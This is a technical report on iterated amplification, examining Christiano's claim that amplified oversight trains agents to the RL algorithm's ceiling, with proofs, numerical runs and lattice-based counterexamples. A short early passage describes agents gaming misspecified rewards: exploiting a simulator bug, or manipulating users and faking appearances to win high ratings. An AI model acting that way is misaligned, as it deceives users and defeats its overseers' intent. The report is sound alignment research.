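# Does iterated amplification reach the performance of the underlying reinforcement learning algorithm?

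## The training scheme and the claim made for it

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems to do work that no person could check unaided. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, developed it in blog posts starting in 2016 and then in a 2018 paper with two co-authors. The method trains a series of AI agents. A person judges what each new agent does with help from many copies of the previous agent, so the judging should improve as the agents do. In March 2017, Christiano argued that, under three conditions, the last agent in the series is as capable as its learning algorithm could have made it with a perfect training signal. Training agents safely would then not make them less capable, which would be unusual for a safety measure.

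### Reinforcement learning and the wrong reward

In reinforcement learning (RL), a system called an agent learns by trial and error. The agent follows a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. Each action or sequence of actions receives a numerical reward, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make highly rewarded behavior more likely. Christiano's 2017 argument concerns model-free RL, in which the algorithm adjusts the policy directly and the agent does not plan ahead using an explicit model of its surroundings.

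The algorithm receives only the reward number, not what the designer meant by it. This hardly matters for Go, because winning is the whole goal and a program can check who won. Most useful work has no such check, so designers reward something they can measure that usually goes along with what they want, and a strong algorithm will find ways to earn the reward without doing what they want. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives the example of an agent that exploits a bug in its simulator. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give one with higher stakes. User satisfaction is easy to measure and seems a fair proxy for long-term benefit to society, but an agent that maximises it may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings. Such an agent is competent but has the wrong aim,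 and a better algorithm would only make it better at pursuing that aim.

A person can supply the reward instead by scoring the agent's work, but this helps only as far as the person can tell good work from bad. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives two examples of tasks where a person can't, which are designing a complicated transit system and managing every detail of the security of a large computer network. Building the transit system would show how well the design works, but each trial would take years and the algorithm needs thousands of them. The agent could also copy what a person does, which is much safer but leaves little hope of outperforming the person. Iterated amplification aims to provide a usable reward for tasks like these by giving the person help.

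### One round of the scheme

The overseer, H, is the person who supplies the reward, and may have tools such as a notebook or a computer. We assume that H, working alone, has already trained the first agent, a₀, to answer simple questions. Christiano's example from October 2016 starts with a question slightly too hard for such an agent: does table salt or table sugar dissolve better in water? The agent replies that it doesn't know.

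H now has twenty seconds to answer the same question and can use the agent freely. H asks one copy of a₀ how people quantify solubility, and learns that they measure how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. H asks a second copy how much salt will dissolve in a litre of water, and it answers 360 grams. A third copy gives 2 kilograms for sugar. H compares the figures and answers that sugar is about six times as soluble as salt (the exact ratio is closer to 5.6).

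No copy of a₀ could have given that answer, and H may not have known it either. H worked out which smaller questions would settle the large one and combined the replies. This step, called amplification, turns an agent into a slower, stronger system by letting the overseer consult the agent many times. The amplified overseer, written Hᴬ, is H working with many copies of an agent A. The example is a toy case, with twenty seconds and three questions. In the 2017 version, H has an hour and consults the agent thousands of times, which makes Hᴬ far too slow and expensive for everyday use.

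Distillation turns the slow system back into a fast one. In the RL form of the scheme, a new agent a₁ answers the salt and sugar question in one go. The amplified overseer works through the question with copies of a₀ and then scores a₁'s answer, and the score is the reward. Training repeats this on many other questions until a₁, by itself, quickly gives the kind of answers the amplified overseer approves of. This is reward learning. In practice the overseer would score only a sample of the attempts, and a model of the overseer's scores would supply the rest.

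Distillation need not use RL. In their 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues used supervised learning, training the agent to predict the amplified overseer's answers, and left RL to future work. The 2017 argument is about RL, in which an agent maximising a reward may also find answers that the overseer would recognise as good but had not thought of. With either method, a₁ does not have to split the question up. Training discards the decomposition, as the 2018 paper points out, and the agent may reach the answer by a completely different route.

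In the next round, a₁ replaces a₀. Suppose the new question is whether dried syrup or dried brine will wash off a floor faster. H can now settle the solubility part with one consultation instead of three, which leaves more of the hour for the rest of the question. H with copies of a₁ trains a₂, H with copies of a₂ trains a₃, and so on.

The scheme assumes that H can find a useful split. OpenAI stated the assumption that a person who cannot do or judge the whole task can still break a given piece into clear smaller components, and can do very small instances directly. To defend a collection of servers and routers, for example, the person might ask one question about attacks on the servers, another about attacks on the routers, and a third about how those attacks might interact. The smallest questions would be something like whether a particular line in a log file looks suspicious. This is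 plausible for network security, but it is a much bigger assumption that every task an RL algorithm could learn can be split this way.

### From ALBA to iterated amplification

Christiano first set the idea out in February 2016, as a specific algorithm called ALBA. By October of that year he was treating amplification as a research problem in its own right. *Scalable AI control* (Christiano, 2017), a set of slides from January, gave the steps in roughly their later form: an expert trains a weak RL agent, the expert and the agent work together and think longer to find better decisions, and the cycle repeats. Code on one slide imports RL from a module named "capabilities" and then defines a function named "hopefully_aligned_agent". This matches the design, in which somebody else supplies the RL algorithm and the scheme has to work with whichever one turns out to be best.

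The March 2017 post, "Benign model-free RL", kept the general strategy but treated ALBA as only one implementation of it. In May 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a critic's summary that gives "ALBA" and "Iterated Distillation and Amplification" (IDA) as two descriptions of the same approach (MIRI, 2018). Christiano (2018) gathered the main posts into a sequence, *Iterated Amplification*, at the end of October, a week after OpenAI announced the paper. Christiano's introduction calls the 2017 post a general outline of iterated amplification, into which one can substitute any algorithms for reward learning, amplification and robustness. The 2017 argument therefore covers a family of methods, and the failure of any one of them, including ALBA, would not refute it.

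### Two claims

In 2017, Christiano made two claims about the series of agents. The safety claim is that every agent in it is benign, his word for one that does not optimise against its users' interests. The performance claim is that the final agent is state-of-the-art, meaning as capable as the underlying RL algorithm can make an agent.

The argument for the safety claim is an induction that starts from a benign human. If training by a benign overseer always produces a benign agent, and amplifying a benign agent always produces a benign overseer, then every later agent and overseer is benign too. Christiano saw that this argument could fail because an agent may be benign only with high probability, and the chance of failure may grow exponentially from round to round. For example, if each consultation independently has a one in ten thousand chance of going wrong, an overseer who makes a thousand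 consultations has nearly a 10% chance of getting at least one bad answer. Christiano thought a stronger definition of amplification could deal with this problem.

The rest of this report concerns the performance claim. Either the performance claim or the safety claim can hold without the other. The agents might stay benign but stop improving at some middling level, or the series might end with a very capable agent working against its users. Christiano thought the performance claim plausible provided that amplification does not get stuck at any level of capability, that a better assistant never makes the overseer worse, and that training preserves the overseer's abilities.

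Performance matters to safety because developers compete. The January 2017 slides compare a "benchmark AI", built from whatever ingredients work, with an "aligned analog" built from the same ingredients. The analog has to be aligned and nearly as efficient as the benchmark, and remain so as the ingredients improve. If nobody can build one, Christiano wrote, developers have an incentive to "skimp" on alignment and unaligned AI will grow in influence. Preventing that would then be a legal and political problem, and its difficulty would depend on how close researchers had come to matching the benchmark. Governments might persuade every developer to accept a system that is 5% worse, but it would be much harder to get them all to accept one that is half as good, across borders and with large sums at stake.

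One simple reason to doubt that the penalty could be zero is that a developer who cares only about capability can choose from a larger set of systems than one who will accept only systems that people can trust. The best system in the larger set is never less capable than the best in the smaller set, and will usually be more capable. The performance claim is that the two are equally capable. This is possible, but it isn't what one would expect by default, so the claim needs an argument to support it.

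### The ceiling

The performance claim also needs an exact standard, which is the RL ceiling, r. For a given RL algorithm with fixed computing power, data and agent size, r is the best capability the algorithm could give an agent if the reward correctly measured what the users want. The claim is that the series of agents reaches r even though no such reward is available, only the judgement of an overseer and the overseer's assistants.

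The definition does not refer to the ability of the overseer or any other human. Suppose that H is a decent club chess player, and that the algorithm, with wins as its reward, can learn to beat every human alive. Then r is superhuman. An agent that learns only from H's unaided opinion of each move might well get stuck around club level, and a series that got stuck there would have failed, even if H approved of its play. If the algorithm is too weak to get beyond beginner level, r is that level, and a series that produces a beginner satisfies the claim. Reaching the ceiling is therefore different from becoming superhuman. A better algorithm raises r, and the overseer has to keep up with it.

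We can estimate r for chess by training on wins and losses, but we can't do this for the transit system because we don't have the correct reward to train on. On the tasks Christiano devised the scheme for, the performance claim therefore compares a real agent with a hypothetical one. Most of the support for the claim has to come from argument or from tasks where the reward can be checked.

A rival who cuts corners doesn't have the correct reward either, and trains on ratings or revenue instead. An agent at the ceiling would serve its users at least as well as anything the rival could build with the same algorithm, but it might still lose the market to the rival's agent if high ratings win markets. The ceiling also covers only the finished agent's performance, not the resources used to train it. The 2017 argument is limited to model-free RL. Christiano expected systems that plan extensively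 with a model of the world to be an obstacle and to need an aligned version of their own.

He put the chance that the strategy could eventually train benign, state-of-the-art model-free agents at "perhaps as high as 50%". That figure is for both claims together, so his odds on performance alone must have been at least as high. The largest technical uncertainty he named was whether training could be robust enough to avoid malign behaviour in general, which is mainly a worry about the safety claim. He had not formalised either claim and was not sure that anyone could do so completely. He also called the notion of capability that the performance argument relies on a "leaky abstraction".

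Christiano's later view is more guarded. In 2021 or after, he replied to a reader who had asked *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that's being pursued?* He still thought IDA was a plausible way to train superhuman systems, but he also thought that there are "capability limits on models trained with IDA". He wrote that he had discussed some of the difficulties before 2018, when it was unclear whether they would require a fundamental change to the algorithm or only minor adjustments. If those limits are below the best performance the underlying RL algorithm can reach, at least one of the three conditions fails.

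## The argument when capability is a single scale

Christiano argued for the performance claim in only a few lines of the 2017 post, listing three conditions and sketching why they would be enough. The argument is easiest to write out in full if a single number measures capability, so that of any two systems one is at least as capable as the other. Christiano had a looser ordering in mind, in which some skills can't be ranked against each other, but the single scale is enough to show how the argument works and where it can go wrong. The conditions and the outline of the proof are his, but the symbols, the line-by-line proof, the numerical runs and the counterexamples are a reconstruction.

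### Three conditions

The scale runs from 0 to 100. When H works with copies of an agent whose capability is a, the amplified overseer has capability f(a). No agent in the series can exceed the RL ceiling, r.

Writing f(a) assumes that two agents at the same level are equally useful to H, and that H's time and number of consultations stay the same from round to round. Nobody knows what f looks like for a real person. *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda*, a critique of ALBA, argues that analysing amplification would require a model of humans as agents with limited computing power, and that no existing model is adequate. The proof below therefore has to assume that f has certain properties, and shows only what follows from them.

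The crossing condition requires that, for every level c between the bottom and the top of the scale, some agent below c gives an amplified overseer above c. That is, there is a level p < c with f(p) > c. The agent at p must be possible, but it doesn't have to belong to the series. Christiano exempted the top level because nothing is above it. The bottom level also needs an exemption because nothing is below it, so we must also assume that the first agent is above 0. This assumption is harmless if H has trained a₀ to answer simple questions.

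Monotonicity means that a better assistant never yields a worse amplified overseer: if a ≥ b, then f(a) ≥ f(b).

Capability preservation concerns training. The new agent should be able to do whatever the overseer can do and the algorithm can learn, which on a single scale means that it reaches at least the lower of the two levels:

aₙ₊₁ ≥ min(f(aₙ), r)

If r = 70, an amplified overseer at 60 must produce an agent at 60 or better, and an amplified overseer at 80 must produce one at 70. The condition sets only a minimum because an agent trained by RL may become more capable than its overseer.

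### Two runs

Suppose r = 70, the first agent is at 20, and each round of training produces an agent at exactly the lower of f(a) and r. In the first run, f(a) = 20 + 0.9a, capped at 100. In the second, the overseer benefits less from a good assistant, and f(a) = 20 + 0.6a.

| Agent | f(a) = 20 + 0.9a | f(a) = 20 + 0.6a |
|---|---|---|
| a₀ | 20 | 20 |
| a₁ | 38 | 32 |
| a₂ | 54.2 | 39.2 |
| a₃ | 68.8 | 43.5 |
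| a₄ | 70 | 46.1 |
| a₅ | 70 | 47.7 |
| a₁₀ | 70 | 49.8 |

In the first run, H with copies of a₃ reaches 81.9, which is more than the algorithm can learn, so a₄ reaches the ceiling and later agents stay there. In the second run, each round shrinks the distance to 50 by 40%, so the agents never quite reach it. Level 50 is a fixed point, a capability that another round of amplification and training leaves unchanged, since 20 + 0.6 × 50 = 50.

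A better algorithm improves only the first run. If r rises from 70 to 90, the first run takes one more round and ends at 90. The second still stalls at 50, so its shortfall grows from 20 points to 40. This would be a serious defect in a scheme that has to work with whatever algorithm turns out to be best. With a weak algorithm, the defect wouldn't show. If r were 45, the second run would reach it at a₄, and a developer might conclude that the scheme worked.

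When capability is the percentage of questions answered correctly, a simple mechanism explains this kind of stall. *Beyond Self-Consistency* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that answers a question and then repeatedly solves it again with its latest attempt in view. In the paper's analysis, each revision corrects a wrong answer with one fixed probability, the fix rate, and spoils a right answer with another, the break rate. If both rates are 20%, a model that starts with 20 right answers out of 100 corrects 16 of the 80 wrong ones and spoils 4 of the 20 right ones, leaving 32 right. This is the same rule as in the second run, 20 + 0.6a. At 50 right answers, each revision corrects ten answers and spoils ten, so accuracy stops improving.

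In general, accuracy stalls at the fix rate divided by the sum of the fix and break rates. With a fix rate of 20%, accuracy gets past 70% only if the break rate is below about 8.6%. In the idealised case that Wu and colleagues analysed, training the model on its own revisions doesn't change this limit. After nine rounds of such training, the model's first attempt is as good as the original model's tenth, so it reaches the same limit sooner. Iterated amplification need not share this limit, because H may correct more errors or spoil fewer right answers with a better assistant, and then the rates change from round to round. They must change in the first run, because even if H never spoiled a right answer, H would have to correct 22.5% of the remaining errors with the help of a₀ and 42% with the help of a₃.

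The performance claim can fail by a small margin. For a rule of the form 20 + ka, the stalling point is 20/(1 − k). With k = 0.72, it is 71.4, just above the ceiling of 70, so the series reaches the ceiling in the eleventh round and the claim is true. With k = 0.71, it is 69.0, so the series stalls about a point below the ceiling and the claim is false. A failure of the claim could therefore mean a small penalty, as here, or a large one, as in the second run.

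### Why the series never falls

Christiano took the agents in the series to be "increasingly powerful". One reason to expect this is that H can always ignore the assistant, so H with copies of a₀ is at least as capable as H alone. H alone trained a₀, and H with copies of a₀ trains a₁, so a₁ should be at least as good as a₀. By monotonicity, H then does at least as well with a₁ as with a₀, so a₂ is at least as good as a₁, and so on.

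This reasoning works if every agent comes out exactly at the lower of f(a) and r. But the preservation condition allows an agent to do better than that, and its successor may then be worse than it is. Suppose that in the second run a₁ comes out at 60 instead of 32, by luck or because RL has taken it past its overseer. H with copies of this agent reaches only 56, and the next agents could be at 56, 53.6 and 52.2, falling towards 50. Ignoring the assistant doesn't help, because H alone is weaker still. H would have to pass on the assistant's answers unchanged and know when to do so.

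The crossing condition and monotonicity rule this out. If an agent is at a level a between the bottom and the top, then by the crossing condition some p below a has f(p) > a. By monotonicity, f(a) is at least f(p), so f(a) > a. Amplification therefore improves on every such agent, however the agent was produced. The next agent is at least as good as the lower of f(a) and r, and neither is below a, so the series can't fall.

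A series that never falls and can't rise above r has to level off. In the first run, the gains can't total more than the 50 points between a₀ and the ceiling. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, made the same argument about coding agents that keep revising their own work. If every revision improves a quality score with a fixed maximum, the gains must shrink towards zero.

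That doesn't show where the series levels off. The gains in the second run shrink from 12 points to 7.2 to 4.3, but we can't tell from these figures alone whether the series was approaching the algorithm's ceiling or getting stuck well below it. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues had a similar problem with real data. In 401 development sessions with coding agents, the amount of code changed fell steadily from one saved revision to the next, but it also fell among programmers working before AI tools existed, so the cause could not be inferred from the decline alone.

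### The proof

The proof uses the supremum of the series, written s, which is the lowest level that no agent in the series exceeds. The series need not contain its supremum. For example, the supremum of 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on is 1, although no member equals 1. We assume for now that r is below the top of the scale.

1. No agent exceeds r, so s is at most r. Suppose that s is strictly below r.
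2. Since s is then between the bottom and the top of the scale, the crossing condition applies to it. There is a level p with p < s and f(p) > s.
3. Some agent aₙ in the series is above p. If none were, p would be a level that no agent exceeds, and s would not be the lowest such level.
4. By monotonicity, f(aₙ) ≥ f(p), so f(aₙ) > s.
5. By capability preservation, aₙ₊₁ is at least as good as the lower of f(aₙ) and r. Both are above s, so aₙ₊₁ > s.
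6. But no agent exceeds s. This is a contradiction, so s is not below r, and therefore s = r.

This shows that the agents come as close to r as we like. To show that one of them reaches r, we apply the crossing condition to r, which gives some p below r with f(p) > r. Because the supremum is r, some agent aₙ is above p, so H with that agent is also above r. The next agent is at least as good as the lower of f(aₙ) and r, which is r, and it can't be better than r, so it is exactly at r. Every later agent stays at r, because f(r) is at least f(aₙ) and so is also above r.

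In the first run, the amplified overseer gets past 70 only if the agent is above about 55.6. At 54.2, a₂ falls just short, but a₃ is above 55.6 and a₄ reaches the ceiling. In the second run, the proof fails at step 2 because the overseer gets above 50 only if the agent is already above 50. The crossing condition is therefore false at 50 and at every higher level.

Christiano supplied the central idea, which is to take the supremum, find a starting point from which amplification would cross it, and note that the series must eventually pass that starting point. He also concluded that the supremum is the RL ceiling and that the series reaches it after finitely many steps. Steps 3 to 5 show where the argument uses monotonicity and preservation.

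Monotonicity is necessary because the series may never contain the agent at p. Suppose H gains 25 points from every assistant (up to a maximum of 100), except that an assistant at exactly 45 produces an amplified overseer at 45. The crossing condition still holds at every level c, since any agent slightly below c, other than the one at 45, lifts the overseer above c. But a series that starts at 20 goes to 45 and stays there, because it skips agents such as the one at 44, which would have led to 69.

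The proof applies the crossing condition only at levels from a₀ up to and including r, so for a given algorithm the condition need not hold above r. Christiano's condition covers the whole scale below the top, which is more than any one algorithm requires. But a scheme that satisfies it doesn't need a new argument each time r rises.

### When the ceiling is the top of the scale

The proof assumed that r is below the top. Christiano instead wrote that the agents are all weaker than the RL algorithm "and so the supremum is not the maximal capability", which doesn't follow if r is the maximum. Take a scale from 0 to 1 with r = 1, and let f(x) = (1 + x)/2, so that each round closes half the remaining distance to the top. Amplification is monotone and crosses every level below 1. If training preserves all capability, a series that starts at 1/2 continues with 3/4, 7/8, 15/16 and so on. Its supremum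 is 1, as the first part of the proof shows, but no agent reaches 1. The proof that some agent reaches r needs the crossing condition to hold at r, and that condition doesn't apply to the top level.

An algorithm is unlikely to reach the top of an open-ended scale such as skill at designing transit systems. But many tasks have a perfect score, and an algorithm might be able to learn sorting or modular arithmetic perfectly. If we define the scale to include only agents the algorithm can produce, the best of those agents is also at the top, by definition.

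How much this matters depends on how fast the agent approaches a perfect score. In the halving example, the agent is only 0.0005 short after ten rounds, which few users would notice. But the rule f(x) = x + (1 − x)²/2 satisfies the same conditions, and an agent that starts at 1/2 and follows it is still about 0.13 short after ten rounds. The argument shows that the gap shrinks towards zero, but not how fast.

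### When "below" can mean "equal"

The crossing condition starts from an agent strictly below the level in question, and the proof fails if agents exactly at that level also count. Let f(x) = x/2 + 1/4 for x below one half and f(x) = 1 from one half upwards, with a ceiling of 0.9. A series that starts at 1/4 continues with 3/8, 7/16 and 15/32, approaching one half but never reaching the jump there. The looser version of the condition still holds at every level below the ceiling, because an agent at exactly one half would lift the overseer to 1. The strict version fails at one half, because no agent below one half lifts the overseer above it.

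Given monotonicity, the looser version means that amplification improves every agent below the maximum. This is a natural paraphrase of Christiano's condition, but it isn't enough for his conclusion. In this example, H does better than the assistant at every level below the maximum, and the series still ends up far below it.

The failure depends on a sudden jump in f. If f rises without jumps and an overseer with an agent at level c gets above c, then an overseer with an agent slightly below c does too, and the two versions of the condition agree. Such jumps are plausible, since an assistant might be of little use for long calculations until its error rate falls below some threshold and then become very useful. In practice, if the series came this close to a threshold, uneven training would probably push some agent over it, so the looser version is a much smaller danger to the scheme than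 the stall in the second run.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues made a similar mistake when they conjectured that picking the best answer from several coding agents could strictly exceed the best single agent's ceiling. Checking the conjecture in Lean, a program that checks proofs, turned up a counterexample with two agents whose best answers are different but equally good. A similar check of Christiano's argument would catch both gaps described here. It would not test whether f is monotone for a real overseer, just as Lean could not test the assumptions Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues made about coding agents.

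Both gaps close if we use a definition that Christiano gave in October 2016. He divided agents into a lower and a higher set, and called the division an obstruction if amplification never leads from the lower set to the higher one. On a single scale, a division at level c can put the agents exactly at c in either set. Suppose that neither kind of division is ever an obstruction. Then the series can't approach a level s without reaching it, because some agent below s lifts the overseer to s or higher, which would bring the series to s after finitely many rounds. If s is below r, the series can't stop at s either, because some agent at or below s lifts the overseer above s, and the next agent is then above s too. The series therefore reaches r in finitely many rounds, even when r is the top of the scale. The halving example doesn't satisfy this requirement, because no agent below 1 lifts the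 overseer to 1.

A series of agents on a real computer can't improve forever, because a finite memory can store only finitely many different agents, and these can occupy only finitely many levels. If amplification improves every agent below the ceiling and training preserves the improvement, the series must eventually reach r. But the number of levels may be astronomically large, and every round requires training a new agent, so even steady progress can be too slow to be useful. If amplification added 0.001 points per round, all three conditions would hold, but the series would need 50,000 rounds to get from 20 to 70.

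## The argument when skills cannot be ranked

The looser ordering Christiano had in mind is a complete lattice, where typically neither of two agents is better overall. His three conditions still make sense in a lattice, but they no longer guarantee that the series reaches the RL ceiling. Two steps of the proof fail, and the series can stop at half the planning ability the algorithm could have learned.

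### Ordering agents by two skills

Suppose we score each agent from 0 to 1 on planning and on checking work for mistakes. An agent at (0.8, 0.3) plans well and checks badly. We count one agent as at least as capable as another only if it scores at least as high on both skills. This agent is therefore more capable than one at (0.4, 0.2), but we can't rank it against one at (0.4, 0.6).

This is a partial order. *Introduction to posets and lattices* (Border, 2019) defines one by three rules: every item is at least as great as itself, a ≥ b and b ≥ c together give a ≥ c, and two different items are never each at least as great as the other. These rules don't require us to rank every pair. Christiano had compared agents in much the same way in his October 2016 post *Capability amplification*, where one policy is at least as good as another if we would be at least as happy with it in any situation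 likely to arise in practice. A reader commented that this sounded like a partial order. It does leave some pairs unranked, because if one policy does better than another in most situations but worse in one, neither is at least as good as the other.

The infimum of two levels is the highest level at or below both, and the supremum is the lowest level at or above both. When each skill has its own score, the infimum takes the lower score on each skill and the supremum takes the higher. For (0.8, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6), the infimum is (0.4, 0.3) and the supremum is (0.8, 0.6). On a single scale, the infimum of two agents' levels is the weaker agent's level, but here it is below both.

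A lattice is a partial order in which every pair of levels has an infimum and a supremum. In a complete lattice, every set of levels has both, including infinite sets. Lagerkvist's *Algebraic Structures* gives the natural numbers as a lattice that isn't complete, since no number is at or above all of them. Pairs of scores from 0 to 1 form a complete lattice, so the levels of an endless series of agents always have a supremum.

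Real agents might not form a lattice. Lagerkvist's example uses grammars. One context-free grammar generates a run of a's, an equally long run of b's and then any number of c's. Another generates any number of a's and then equally long runs of b's and c's. No context-free grammar generates exactly the strings common to both. There isn't a best approximation from below either, because we can always extend a context-free grammar that generates only some of these strings so that it generates one more. If abilities behaved like this, there might be no highest level at or below both the overseer and the ceiling, and Christiano's preservation condition would refer to a level that doesn't exist.

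If we grant the lattice, monotonicity reads as before, and capability preservation becomes

aₙ₊₁ ≥ inf(f(aₙ), r)

If the amplified overseer is at (0.9, 0.4) and the ceiling is (0.6, 0.8), the new agent must be at (0.6, 0.4) or better. The crossing condition again applies at every level except the bottom, (0, 0), and the top, (1, 1). Border defines "strictly greater" as at least as great and not equal, so an overseer who beats a level c on one skill and ties on the other is above c.

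### A skill the algorithm cannot learn

Let r = (1, 0.5), so the algorithm could learn to plan perfectly but can't get past 0.5 in checking. Amplification adds 0.2 to each skill, up to a maximum of 1, except that the amplified overseer's planning can't pass 0.5 while both of the assistant's skills are at or below 0.5. This could happen if H can build longer plans only with an assistant that either plans well enough to supply large pieces or checks well enough to catch mistakes in joining small ones.

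All three conditions hold. Amplification is monotone because a better assistant can free H from the exception but never bring it into force. For preservation, let training produce an agent at exactly inf(f(a), r). The crossing condition takes more checking:

- If c has a skill above 0.5, an agent slightly below c also has that skill above 0.5. The exception doesn't apply, so amplification adds 0.2 to both skills and lifts H above c.
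- If c has planning below 0.5 and checking at or below 0.5, an agent slightly below c works again, because H still has room to improve planning up to 0.5.
- If c has planning of exactly 0.5 and checking at or below 0.5, an agent slightly below c brings H to 0.5 in planning and past c in checking. For example, an agent at (0.4, 0.4) gives an overseer at (0.5, 0.6), which is above (0.5, 0.5).

The table shows a series that starts at (0.2, 0.2), first with this ceiling and then with one that is slightly higher for checking.

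| Agent | r = (1, 0.5) | r = (1, 0.51) |
|---|---|---|
| a₀ | (0.2, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.2) |
| a₁ | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.4) |
| a₂ | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.51) |
| a₃ | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.7, 0.51) |
| a₄ | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.9, 0.51) |
| a₅ | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0.51) |

With the lower ceiling, H and copies of a₂ reach (0.5, 0.7). The only improvement is in checking, which the algorithm can't learn any further, so a₃ is no better than a₂. The algorithm could learn planning up to 1, but the ceiling on checking keeps planning at 0.5 forever.

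The proof fails at step 5. The supremum of the series is s = (0.5, 0.5), and H with a₁ is above it at (0.5, 0.6). Christiano's sketch then relies on reward learning to "keep it above the supremum". This works on a single scale, because the lower of two levels above s is also above s. Here the overseer exceeds s only in checking and the ceiling exceeds s only in planning, so their infimum is equal to s, not above it.

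We could exclude the example by reading "above" as "better at both skills". But nobody can beat a perfect planning score, so no overseer can be above (1, 0.5) in that sense, and we would have to exempt many more levels. H would also have to keep improving at skills that the algorithm can't learn.

The series would also have escaped if a₂ had by chance come out at (0.51, 0.5), and it would have reached the ceiling three rounds later. Other examples are harder to escape. Suppose that, while the assistant's checking is at or below 0.5, amplification only rounds its planning up to the next hundredth. The crossing condition still holds, since an agent just below c raises H to at least c's planning score and above c's checking score. But a series that starts at (0.2, 0.2) now ends at (0.2, 0.5), and if an agent comes out at 0.205 in planning, the series reaches only 0.21 in planning.

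### A starting point that no agent passes

Step 3 of the proof, which concludes that some agent in the series is above the starting point p, also fails. Suppose the nth agent is at (1 − 1/n, 1 − 1/n), so the series begins (0, 0), (1/2, 1/2), (2/3, 2/3). Suppose also that scores can go up to 2, so the supremum, (1, 1), isn't the highest possible level. The level (1, 0) is below the supremum, but no agent is at or above it, because none reaches 1 in planning. If H needs an assistant at (1, 0) to get past (1, 1), monotonicity doesn't imply that H can do so with any agent in the series.

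When skills are scored separately, we can repair this step by also applying the crossing condition at (1, 0). Some agent with planning below 1 and no checking ability must then bring H's planning to at least 1. The series eventually contains an agent at least as good as that one, so a later agent reaches 1 in planning if the ceiling allows it. The same reasoning applies to checking at (0, 1). An overseer who meets the crossing condition therefore can't produce this series.

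Other lattices have no level like (1, 0). Suppose agents come in two kinds, each with its own ladder of levels, and we can't rank a level on one ladder against a level on the other. Both ladders start above a common bottom level, where the assistant is useless. The lowest level above both ladders is s, and the only level above s is the top.

The left ladder has a rung for every number between 0 and 1, and amplification halves the distance to 1. The right ladder has the same rungs plus one at 1. On the right ladder, amplification doubles any number below one half, and an assistant at one half or higher takes H to the rung at 1. An assistant at s also takes H to that rung. The crossing condition holds at s because an assistant at 0.6 on the right ladder lifts H above s. But a series that starts on the left ladder keeps climbing towards s and never reaches it, even if the algorithm could learn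 everything. So the conditions are again true and the performance claim is again false, this time with nothing lost in training.

### Two fixed-point theorems

To find out where a series ends up, we can combine amplification and training in a single function:

g(a) = inf(f(a), r)

This is the next agent if training preserves exactly as much as the condition requires. If f is monotone, so is g. If the series of agents stops changing, it has reached a fixed point, where g(a) = a. Two standard theorems describe the fixed points of monotone functions.

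By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, a monotone function g on a complete lattice has a least fixed point, which is the infimum of all the levels x with g(x) ≤ x. Tarski (1955), in *A Lattice-Theoretical Fixpoint Theorem and Its Applications*, recounts that he and Bronisław Knaster proved a version for sets in 1927 and that he found the general theorem in 1939. Lagerkvist, in *Fixed Points*, gives a short proof. Let y be the infimum. Whenever g(x) ≤ x, we have y ≤ x, and so g(y) ≤ g(x) ≤ x. So g(y) is a lower bound for these levels, and g(y) ≤ y because y is their greatest lower bound. Applying g to both sides gives g(g(y)) ≤ g(y), so g(y) is itself one of these levels and y ≤ g(y). Therefore g(y) = y.

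The theorem shows that a fixed point exists, but it doesn't show whether a series of agents reaches one. On the left ladder, g is monotone, but the series approaches s, which isn't a fixed point.

Kleene's theorem rules this out by assuming that the function preserves suprema of increasing sequences. This means that if the levels x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ x₃ ≤ … have supremum x, then g(x₁), g(x₂), g(x₃), … have supremum g(x), so the function can't jump at the limit of such a sequence. If we start at the bottom and apply g repeatedly, the supremum of the results is the least fixed point. The stalled run on the single scale approached its fixed point of 50 in this way.

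Training starts from a₀, not from the bottom of the lattice, where an assistant may be no help. Cousot and Cousot (1979) proved in *Constructive Versions of Tarski's Fixed Point Theorems* that the iteration can start from any level that g doesn't lower, and that it then converges to the least fixed point at or above that level. *The Algebra of Iterative Constructions* (2026) calls this result the Tarski–Kantorovich principle.

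### A repaired theorem

Christiano did not state the following theorem. The mathematics is Cousot and Cousot's, and its application to amplification is worked out here.

Suppose that a₀ is at or below r and that the first round produces an agent at least as good as the initial one, so g(a₀) ≥ a₀. Suppose also that g is monotone and preserves suprema of increasing sequences. If each new agent's level is g applied to the previous agent's level, the levels converge to the least level c that satisfies both c ≥ a₀ and g(c) ≤ c. This limit is r exactly when no level below r satisfies both conditions.

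1. Since g(a₀) ≥ a₀ and g is monotone, the series never falls. Let s be its supremum.
2. Because g preserves the supremum, g(s) is the supremum of a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on. Leaving out a₀ makes no difference, so g(s) = s.
3. Take any c at or above a₀ with g(c) ≤ c. Then a₁ = g(a₀) ≤ g(c) ≤ c. The same reasoning applies to a₂ and every later agent, so s ≤ c. This makes s the least such level.
4. The ceiling is one of these levels, because g never exceeds r. So s is at or below r, and it equals r unless another such level lies below r.

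For separately scored skills, requiring that no such c lies below r means that at every level from a₀ up to but not including r, H with an assistant at that level must beat the assistant in at least one skill that the algorithm can still improve. The first counterexample fails this requirement at (0.5, 0.5), where H improves only checking and the algorithm can improve only planning.

Christiano's crossing condition depends on the overseer but not on the algorithm. That was an advantage on a single scale, but in a lattice, whether the series reaches the algorithm's ceiling can depend on which algorithm is used. In the first counterexample, the series reaches the ceiling when it is (0.5, 0.5), fails when it is (1, 0.5) and succeeds when it is (1, 0.51). A developer who had tested the scheme only with the weakest of these algorithms would not have found out that it fails with the next.

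The theorem assumes that training preserves no more than the minimum. If some agents are better than this, monotonicity ensures that every agent is at least as good as its counterpart in the minimal series. A series that would have converged to r therefore still does, and one that would have stalled might keep improving.

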